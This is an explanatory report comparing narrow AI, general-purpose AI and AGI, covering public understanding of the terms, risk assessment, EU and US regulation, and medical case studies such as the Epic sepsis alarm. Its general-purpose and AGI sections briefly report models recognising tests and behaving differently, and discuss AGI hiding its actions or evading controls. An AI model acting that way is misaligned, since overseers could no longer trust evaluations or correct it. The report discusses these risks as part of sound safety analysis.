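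Todd would prefer people to name the ability they mean, such as automating AI research or doing most remote work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should give up AGI as a goal, partly because the term creates an "illusion of consensus". More specific terms would make it easier to check a company's claims, but they are less catchy, as Todd admits, and nearly all online searches are still for "AI" and "AGI".

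### "AI" on its own

Most people just say "AI", and they mean different things by it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind. About three in ten named chatbots, and 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Programs that screen job applicants, score loans or read medical scans do not appear in the published list, which covers every type of answer given by at least 3% of people. So many readers of a headline about "AI" turning down thousands of borrowers will probably picture something like ChatGPT.

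People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In an earlier YouGov poll that offered ten options, 20% chose robotic automation and 13% chose text generators. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports that the most common definition in a US sample was "a human-like computer capable of learning", but this combines the most popular adjectives, nouns and verbs, so few people may have used that exact phrase. The definition leaves out how many tasks the computer can do and how well, which is what separates the three categories.

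A Swiss survey suggests that opinions about one kind of AI may spill over to another. Baumann, Urman and colleagues questioned about 1,500 adults in early 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and a similar number in summer 2023, after it (*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, 2025). They asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven kinds of decision, including granting loans, choosing job candidates for interview and releasing prisoners. Averaged over the seven, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%. The share of answers in favour of leaving the decision entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%.

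ChatGPT was not built to make any of these decisions. Baumann and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have imagined a more autonomous general intelligence instead of the statistical models in wide use. To prevent this, they had given everyday examples in the instructions, such as Alexa and facial recognition, and told people to disregard "unrealistic" systems such as Skynet and HAL 9000, computers that kill people in films. Mentioning Skynet may have backfired, but both groups saw the same questionnaire, so this cannot easily explain the change.

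The survey does not show what people imagined. A simpler explanation is that news reports about chatbots inventing facts and repeating biases may have made people warier of automated decisions in general. Baumann and colleagues think such reports probably contributed. Some of that caution could be justified, since narrow systems can be biased too, but an invented court case in a chatbot's answer is not evidence about the accuracy of a credit score.

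Experts and lawmakers can misunderstand each other in the same way. Krafft and colleagues, cited by the Institute for Law & AI, found that AI researchers more often define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance. Krafft and colleagues suggest that the policymakers' kind of definition may steer policy towards future threats. Judges in many countries also interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so if a law regulates "advanced AI" without defining it, a judge may read the phrase differently from the experts who proposed it.

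### How a true statement becomes false

Suppose a company installs a chess program in its staff room. The IT manager writes in a memo, "This AI has only one use, so we only need to check that use." The manager is right, because apart from ordinary software faults, the worst the program can do is play bad chess.

A year later the company puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries. The manager has read that generative AI is "task-specific" and copies the sentence into the new memo, but it is false of the chatbot. Although the company intends the chatbot only for delivery questions, customers can ask it for legal advice, medical advice or computer code, and it may well try to help unless the company has blocked such requests.

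After the chatbot gives a few embarrassing answers, the manager writes a better rule: "Our staff will catch this AI's mistakes, because they know the work better than it does." This may well be true of experienced staff and a chatbot with GPT-4's weaknesses. It would almost certainly be false of AGI, which is usually defined partly by its ability to match or surpass people. Staff might still catch some of an AGI's errors, but they couldn't count on knowing the work better than it does.

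The second rule could also fail long before AGI, because it depends on performance, and a general-purpose model can be better than the staff at one task while remaining worse at others. All three memos would be about "AI", so the manager couldn't tell from the wording that the old reasoning no longer applied.

### Who knows what AGI stands for?

According to Todd, about 70% of attendees at the largest AI conference could apparently say what "AGI" stands for, compared with 10% of the public. The conference figure appears to come from an informal survey that the blogger nablatheta describes in *My hobby*. In late 2024, nablatheta asked strangers at NeurIPS, a very large AI research conference, what AGI stands for. Of the 38 people who answered, 63% got it right. The wrong guesses included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence".

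Those 38 people were passersby who agreed to stop. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 47% to 77%. nablatheta repeated the survey with 115 people in 2025, and Todd's 70% may come from that survey.

The 10% figure for the public is harder to trace and is best treated as a guess. nablatheta asked some people on the street and concluded that the share "would round down to 0%", but did not conduct a national poll.

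Polls that ask people whether they have heard of AGI may overstate how many understand the term. In Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, three in five US adults said they had seen, heard or read at least something about artificial general intelligence, but some may only have recognised the words "artificial intelligence". Claiming to have heard of a term is easier than explaining it, as YouGov's 2026 survey suggests for the abbreviation "LLM". YouGov told people that tools like ChatGPT are built on LLMs and asked what the letters stand for. Only 34% correctly identified "large language model", and only 41% of daily AI users did.

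Knowing what the letters stand for is also different from understanding the idea. Someone can recite "artificial general intelligence" and still think it means ChatGPT. People may also have firm views about machines that outthink humans without having heard the abbreviation, so nablatheta polled Americans with a description instead. In mid-2025, 25% thought such AI would ever be possible, and about half a year later 35% did. The blog post treats these as opinions about AGI, but the poll described superhuman AI, which is a higher standard by most definitions, so it blurred two categories even though it was designed to get around the terminology.

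### What a label changes

Several experiments have tested whether a system's name affects how people judge it, although they compared words like "algorithm" and "robot", not the three categories. The most detailed is *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021). In its first study, 397 people, mostly from the UK, each saw one of ten terms and rated what it brought to mind. People thought of "artificial intelligence" as more complex than an "automated system", more human-like than most of the other terms, and more capable than "machine learning", even though developers build most modern AI with machine learning.

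Langer and colleagues asked people whether a system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The system's label made no significant difference to the answers. The researchers suggest that the direct comparison led people to think of every system simply as "not a human".

In the second study, 622 people read a story about an employee named Chris. In one version, a system assigned Chris a machine part to check, and in the other, it evaluated Chris's calls with customers. Within each version, only the name of the system changed, though some people read about a human manager instead. Overall, people rated an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" as fairer than "artificial intelligence" and trusted it more. But the "sophisticated statistical model" got the highest ratings for evaluating calls and the lowest for assigning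 work.

These differences can change the conclusion of a study. Lee found no significant difference in trust between a human manager and an algorithm when either assigned work. Langer and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot". When they called it "artificial intelligence" or an "algorithm", people trusted it significantly less than the manager. Two research teams could therefore disagree about whether people trust the same system because they gave it different names.

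Other experiments found little or no effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), 954 people read descriptions of fictitious products in either human-like or plainly technical language. The human-like descriptions did not make people trust the products more overall, and the type of product seemed to matter more. In a survey experiment, GovAI, an AI policy research group, asked people how far they agreed that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" are technologies that need careful management. The choice of term made no difference to their answers, perhaps because it is easy to agree that almost any powerful technology does.

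## The risk questions each category raises

A hospital that wants AI to advise doctors on treatment could buy a program that only calculates doses, or a chatbot that answers any medical question. One day it might be able to use an AGI. A safety assessor would ask different questions about each.

| | Main questions | Useful evidence | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Does it work for this use and these people? Who bears its errors? | Trials on similar people, with results for each group | The developer and the organisation using it |
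| General-purpose AI | What could people use it for that nobody tested? Do tests predict its behaviour in use? What happens if many services depend on one model? | Wide-ranging tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, monitoring after release | The model's developer, companies that build on the model, and organisations that use their products |
| AGI | Could people still correct or stop it? Who would control it? What would become of human work? | Tests for resistance to oversight, shutdown drills, contracts and ownership, employment data | Developers and governments |

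The questions in each row also apply to the rows below it. For example, a chatbot or an AGI that recommends a dose has to get the dose right for the patient, just as a dosing program does.

### Narrow AI

Suppose the hospital buys a program that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much can cause dangerous bleeding, and too little can leave the patient at risk of a stroke. Because the program has only one use, the assessor can decide in advance what counts as success and then measure it.

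An average can still mislead. Suppose the program recommended a safe dose for 95% of patients in the developer's trial, and a fifth of those patients were over 75. The result could hide a large difference between age groups:

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 87% = 95%

A hospital that treated only people over 75 would get unsafe advice in 13% of cases rather than 5%. The best evidence is therefore a trial on patients like the hospital's own, with separate results for each group. The trial should also compare the program with doctors working unaided, because 13% might still be an improvement.

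The trial result also counts every unsafe dose as one error, whoever it harms. A developer that feared lawsuits over bleeding could tune the program towards lower doses, which might cause more strokes that nobody traced back to the software. Patients bear the harm either way and may never learn that a program was involved.

The developer holds the training data and trial results, so it has to describe the program's purpose and known weaknesses honestly. The hospital has to check that its patients resemble those in the trial, and keep checking as its patient population changes. The doctor who signs the prescription is a further safeguard, but a weak one if the program is nearly always right and the doctor has two minutes per patient.

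### General-purpose AI

Now suppose the hospital buys a chatbot built on a general-purpose model. Doctors will ask it about warfarin but also about rare diseases, and nurses will use it to translate instructions for patients going home. If patients can use it too, some will ask whether to stop taking their medicine. The hospital can test the uses it has thought of, but it also needs a way to look for the others.

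The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models have played a part in suicides and other incidents among vulnerable people, sometimes by supporting their harmful beliefs and plans. It calls for fast, wide-ranging searches for risks that developers do not know about before a model is released. Such a search can show that a problem exists, but if it finds nothing, the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

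Even for a known use, a system can pass every test and still make many errors. Suppose testers ask the chatbot 300 medical questions and get no dangerous answers. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, staff who ask 10,000 questions a month would get about 100 dangerous answers.

The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what staff will ask, which is rarely true. For AI agents, the Singapore Consensus describes consistent gaps between benchmark results and reliability on real tasks. Results also depend on the set-up, as they did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so a hospital that connects the chatbot to its patient records may be using a rather different system from the one the developer tested.

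Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw so many signs of this awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it did not consider its own tests reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it has the goals and values its developers intended). If a model behaves better in tests than in use, adding more questions of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

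What happens after release therefore matters more for the chatbot than for the dosing program. Bengio and colleagues recommend studying effects on mental health through real-world trials and a gradual release, as with new medicines. The hospital could similarly give the chatbot to a few doctors and check every answer before letting anyone else use it.

When many hospitals use the same model, they can all fail at once, a risk that no hospital can see by looking only at its own chance of failure. Suppose 50 hospitals each face a 2% chance per year that a faulty update will corrupt their treatment advice. If they use 50 unrelated systems, about one hospital a year will have the problem, and the others can take its patients or notice that their own advice is different. If they all use the same model, the average is still one hospital a year, but there is a 2% chance each year that all 50 fail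 together. Sharing a model also means that more people look for faults and that one correction can reach every hospital, but this is little help on the day of the failure, when no hospital has a working system to compare with.

Responsibility is harder to assign than with the dosing program. The developer can study the model but does not know the hospital's patients, and the hospital does not know how the developer trained it. A third company may have built the chatbot, and it depends on the other two for information. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot monitor every use or recall the model after finding a fault.

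### AGI

An AGI could read every patient's records, order tests, choose treatments itself and adjust them as results came in. Doctors could still overrule it, but they would often be wrong to do so, which would make their checks a much weaker safeguard.

People could lose the ability to stop such a system in two ways. It might resist, by hiding what it was doing or evading the controls on it, which is what safety researchers usually mean by loss of control. Or a hospital might come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would endanger patients. The hospital could test for dependence with a one-day drill in which staff worked without the AI. Testing for resistance is much harder, because a system that can hide its behaviour might also behave well during the test.

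People disagree about whether any current system is AGI, so the evidence about AGI's risks comes from models that may fall short of it. According to the Singapore Consensus, behaviour that undermines human control is now a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which makes the oversight harder for people to check. Bengio and colleagues want researchers to set clear limits on such behaviour, keep models' written reasoning honest and readable, and verify the AI systems that supervise others. These findings are good reasons not to rely on today's tests as proof that an AGI would be safe. They don't establish that an AGI would resist human control, which also depends on how developers train it and what they allow it to do.

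Evidence about who would control an AGI has to come from contracts, ownership and law, because laboratory tests can't show it. Control matters because a company that supplied the treatment decisions for most hospitals could influence which drugs doctors used and how much care cost, even if every decision was medically reasonable. OpenAI and Microsoft tried to settle one part of this question in advance with their former AGI clause.

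Replacing doctors with an AGI would affect trainees as well as the doctors who lost their jobs. Trainees learn by making decisions under supervision, so a hospital that left most decisions to an AGI might eventually have nobody qualified to question it. Hiring and wage data could show such a change only after it had begun. Developers can build ways to stop a system, but governments would have to decide how to share its benefits and who should keep practising medicine.

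Some of these concerns apply before AGI. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control, labour-market effects and threats to human autonomy as risks of general-purpose AI. Such risks become more serious as systems' performance and autonomy increase, and there is no reason to expect a sudden change when someone declares a system to be AGI.

### How scope decides which harms count

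The Safety Report narrowed its focus in 2026 to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues made the change after consultation, partly because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and partly to complement other bodies such as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

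Some of these "emerging" risks have already caused documented harm, and they are not necessarily the most harmful ones. Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives worse advice to women than to men. The 2025 edition covered this kind of bias, but the 2026 edition would probably cover it only as a failure of reliability, if at all. Neither edition would cover the same fault in the dosing program, because the program is narrow. Both would cover a criminal's use of a general-purpose model to attack the hospital's computers.

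The narrower focus is defensible, because a report that tries to cover every risk may cover none of them well. But someone who compared the two editions without reading the footnote might take the shorter list of risks to mean that bias and privacy had become less serious, when only the report's scope had changed.

The Singapore Consensus also limits its scope by type of technology. It excludes self-driving cars because they are narrow, which doesn't mean they have been found safe. It also recommends simulations to find out whether general-purpose vision models could help many people misuse autonomous drones. A drone can therefore be in scope because of the model that guides it, while a conventional self-driving car is out of scope even if it kills someone. A car built on a language model, like Waymo's experimental EMMA, would arguably be in scope too.

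### The same division in EU law

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI at the model level and most other AI according to how it is used. The two sets of duties take effect at different times, and the gap widened in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| What the duties cover | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| New GPAI models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | Unchanged |
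| GPAI models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The provider of a GPAI model must document it for the authorities, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission, only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. If the hospital's chatbot uses a smaller model, the model's provider should give useful documents to the company that built the chatbot, but the Act does not require the provider to test for systemic risks.

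The duties for high-risk systems are closer to the questions an assessor would ask about narrow AI. The recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list the risks these duties address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The duties could apply to both the dosing program and the chatbot from August 2028, if they are medical devices that need an outside assessment. Existing medical-device law applies in the meantime. Hiring software has no comparable pre-sale approval system, though employers must still obey laws on discrimination and data protection.

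Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers both narrow and general-purpose AI, but the legal test depends on whether the system is intended to make such images. An app designed to "undress" people in photographs breaks the law because of its intended purpose alone. A general image generator breaks it if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

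#### Reasons for the delay and objections to it

The stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for assessing products were late. Lawmakers concluded that starting on time would raise costs too much. The Commission had proposed linking the start date to a decision that the standards and other tools were available, but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the duties will now start even if the standards are late again.

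According to the recitals, the Omnibus simplifies the rules without reducing protection. This is hard to accept for the period of the delay, because someone whom a biased program rejects for a job in early 2027 will lack the safeguards due under the original timetable.

The exemption for older systems is a more lasting problem. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. For systems used by private employers and banks, the rule rewards companies that release a product early and leave its design unchanged, although an old hiring program can be just as biased as a new one.

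The case for some delay is still reasonable. Without standards or working authorities, companies could spend a lot on paperwork that nobody is ready to check. But this argument supports a later start date, not an open-ended exemption for products that don't change.

The Omnibus also made it easier to look for bias. To find out whether a program treats ethnic groups differently, a developer may need data on ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. The amended Act lets more developers and users process such data when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, but it does not require them to check for bias.

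#### Where AGI fits

The Act has no category for AGI and does not appear to use the term. The nearest category is a GPAI model with systemic risk, one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can place a model in this category even if its training compute is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

This test compares models with each other rather than with people, so an AGI would almost certainly meet it without anyone first having to agree that it was AGI. The law therefore avoids the problem in OpenAI and Microsoft's contract. Recital 110 of the Act also lists problems of human control and models that copy themselves as possible systemic risks. But the duties fall on the provider and mainly cover testing, security and incidents. They don't determine who should control an AGI or what should happen to people whose work it takes over.

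### Two US laws

American states have made a similar distinction. California's SB 53 regulates the developers of the largest models, while Colorado's SB 26-189 regulates software that helps make important decisions about people.

| | California SB 53 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Companies of any size that supply or use software that materially influences decisions on jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters |
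| Main harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Someone loses an opportunity or service, or gets much worse terms |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents; send the state summaries of certain risk assessments | Notify people; explain bad outcomes within 30 days; let people correct data and ask for human review |
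| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

MultiState (2025) describes SB 53 as aimed at "catastrophic risks". One of these is a model escaping the control of its developer or user, so the law addresses a question usually asked about AGI without having to define AGI. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes the law's findings, which acknowledge that smaller companies or less advanced models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new laws may then be necessary.

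Colorado took almost the opposite approach. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's rules on "high-risk artificial intelligence systems" with rules on "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or similar output for decisions about individuals. Coverage does not depend on how wide a range of tasks the software can do. A simple scoring formula can qualify, while a general chatbot is exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid them.

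The law also sets standards for human review so that it doesn't become a formality. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and look at the relevant evidence rather than simply accept the software's output. A doctor with two minutes per patient might not meet that standard. However, companies have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The Colorado law is weaker than the 2024 act it replaced, which never took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that legislators dropped the earlier act's general duty of reasonable care and yearly impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links worries about overregulation to the rewrite,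 to the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws, and to the EU's delay.

Businesses still want more time. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that the promise is not binding. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules. In May an unresolved lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI also threatened to delay the law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave the start date as 1 January 2027.

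California's own rules on automated decisions start on the same day, so the state will regulate both frontier models and decisions about individuals. The decision rules apply only where software substantially replaces human judgement. If a doctor understands the program's advice, weighs it against other information and has the power to reject it, the California rules do not apply. Colorado's law could still apply, because it also covers software that only assists a decision.

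Neither SB 53 nor the Colorado law covers bad treatment advice well. If the hospital's chatbot recommended the wrong dose to 100 patients over a year, the harm would not come from a single incident, so it would probably not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. In Colorado, the hospital might have to tell patients that it used the software. But patients have a right to an explanation and a human review only if they lose access to care or get worse terms, and a patient who receives the wrong dose has not been refused treatment. Those patients would have to rely mainly on medical-device regulation and malpractice law.

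## Harm from narrow AI in medicine

Real hospitals use systems as narrow as the imaginary dosing program, such as ones that only score patients or mark spots on a video. Researchers have studied in detail the harm some of these systems can do. The two best-known cases date from 2019 and 2021. Better versions of both systems now exist, so these cases are partly out of date.

### Predicting cost to find illness

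Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps choose who gets one. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, using the inputs, scores and outcomes for one widely used product.

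The software used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the cost of their care in the coming year. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose predicted cost was above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The scores worked as a forecast of cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

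Cost was a poor proxy for illness because Black patients received less care than equally ill White patients. For the same number of chronic illnesses, their care cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' prejudices. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the bias, because the software learned to predict costs that were already lower for Black patients.

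The paper reports two experiments that are easy to confuse. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, which measures the size of the gap, not the effect of a better program. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. The group selected by a model that predicted cost was 14.1% Black, compared with 26.7% for a model that predicted active chronic illness. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) attributes the 46.5% to replacing cost with illness, but that change produced the 26.7% figure.

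Predicting cost made some sense, since the programmes aim partly to save money. Patients selected by predicted illness accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected by predicted cost. However, Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce overall spending.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking the sickest of them would have made it 26.9%.

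*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) stresses that the study covered only one program at one hospital. It also notes that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version, though this doesn't show how many health systems switched to it. Predicting cost was normal practice in 2019, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used programs by how well they did it.

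### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it before anyone had independently evaluated it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported. An AUC of 0.63 means that, given one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, the model will give the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Sánchez reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of the other stays. Only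 12% of its alerts were correct.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, while the researchers used a clinical definition. Part of the gap between the two results may therefore have come from billing codes being a poor proxy for sepsis, as cost was for illness, rather than from any drop in performance outside the hospitals where Epic built the model. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise after a doctor had already begun to suspect an infection.

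Later tests give better evidence that the model's performance depends on where it is used. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside tests of the first model. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, where a good alarm would be especially useful.

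#### Why most alerts can be false

Even a much better alarm can be wrong most of the time if few patients have the illness. Suppose 2% of 10,000 patients are ill, and a system flags 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones:

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 alerts, or about 14%, are correct. The system classifies 89.8% of patients correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would classify 98% correctly without detecting any cases.

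False alerts take up staff time and can result in unnecessary tests and treatment. They also lead people to ignore the alarm. A nurse who sees six false alerts for every true one has a good reason to finish another job before responding to the next alert.

The share of correct alerts also depends on how many patients are ill. If the same system were used on a ward where 10% of patients were ill, it would raise 800 true alerts and 900 false ones for every 10,000 patients, so 47% would be correct. A hospital therefore can't assume it will get the same share of correct alerts as another hospital.

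#### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the new version trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, which addresses two of the main criticisms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, with both set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

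| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, it wrongly flagged only 4% of visits without sepsis, yet four out of five alerts were false because fewer than 2% of the visits in the analysis involved sepsis.

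The sites also needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could alert at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

These results may make the alarm look slightly better than it is. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert might prompt a doctor to order them. The study also wasn't designed to test whether the alarm saved lives. Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version.

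### Doctors who get used to the help

A system can also do harm by changing how doctors work. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and removes them. Detection software helps by marking suspicious spots on the video.

Four Polish clinics introduced this software in late 2021. It then turned on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

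Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, suspected that over-reliance on AI partly explained the fall.

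This was an observational study, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients, which could hide other differences. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

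The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, going from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. So the doctors may have been missing mainly less serious growths.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

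| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while they had AI.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any loss of skill may be temporary. Another possible explanation is that the Norwegian trial excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which could be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Finally, three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase,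 so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

The evidence is stronger that doctors follow bad advice while the AI is running. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists classified correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82% to 46%.

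Real products are wrong far less often than the AI in this experiment, and no patient's health was at stake, but even the experts were clearly vulnerable to wrong advice. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI, so the weakness is not unique to AI.

An AI system can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked without AI and 39% when they used it. The study was small and deliberately included unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that some readers treat an unmarked image as a healthy one.

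### Trials in which narrow AI helped

The best evidence in favour of narrow medical AI comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

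Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary group, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group. There was no sign that the AI group had more missed cancers. In that group, 1.55 women per 1,000 were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the ordinary group, a difference that could be due to chance.

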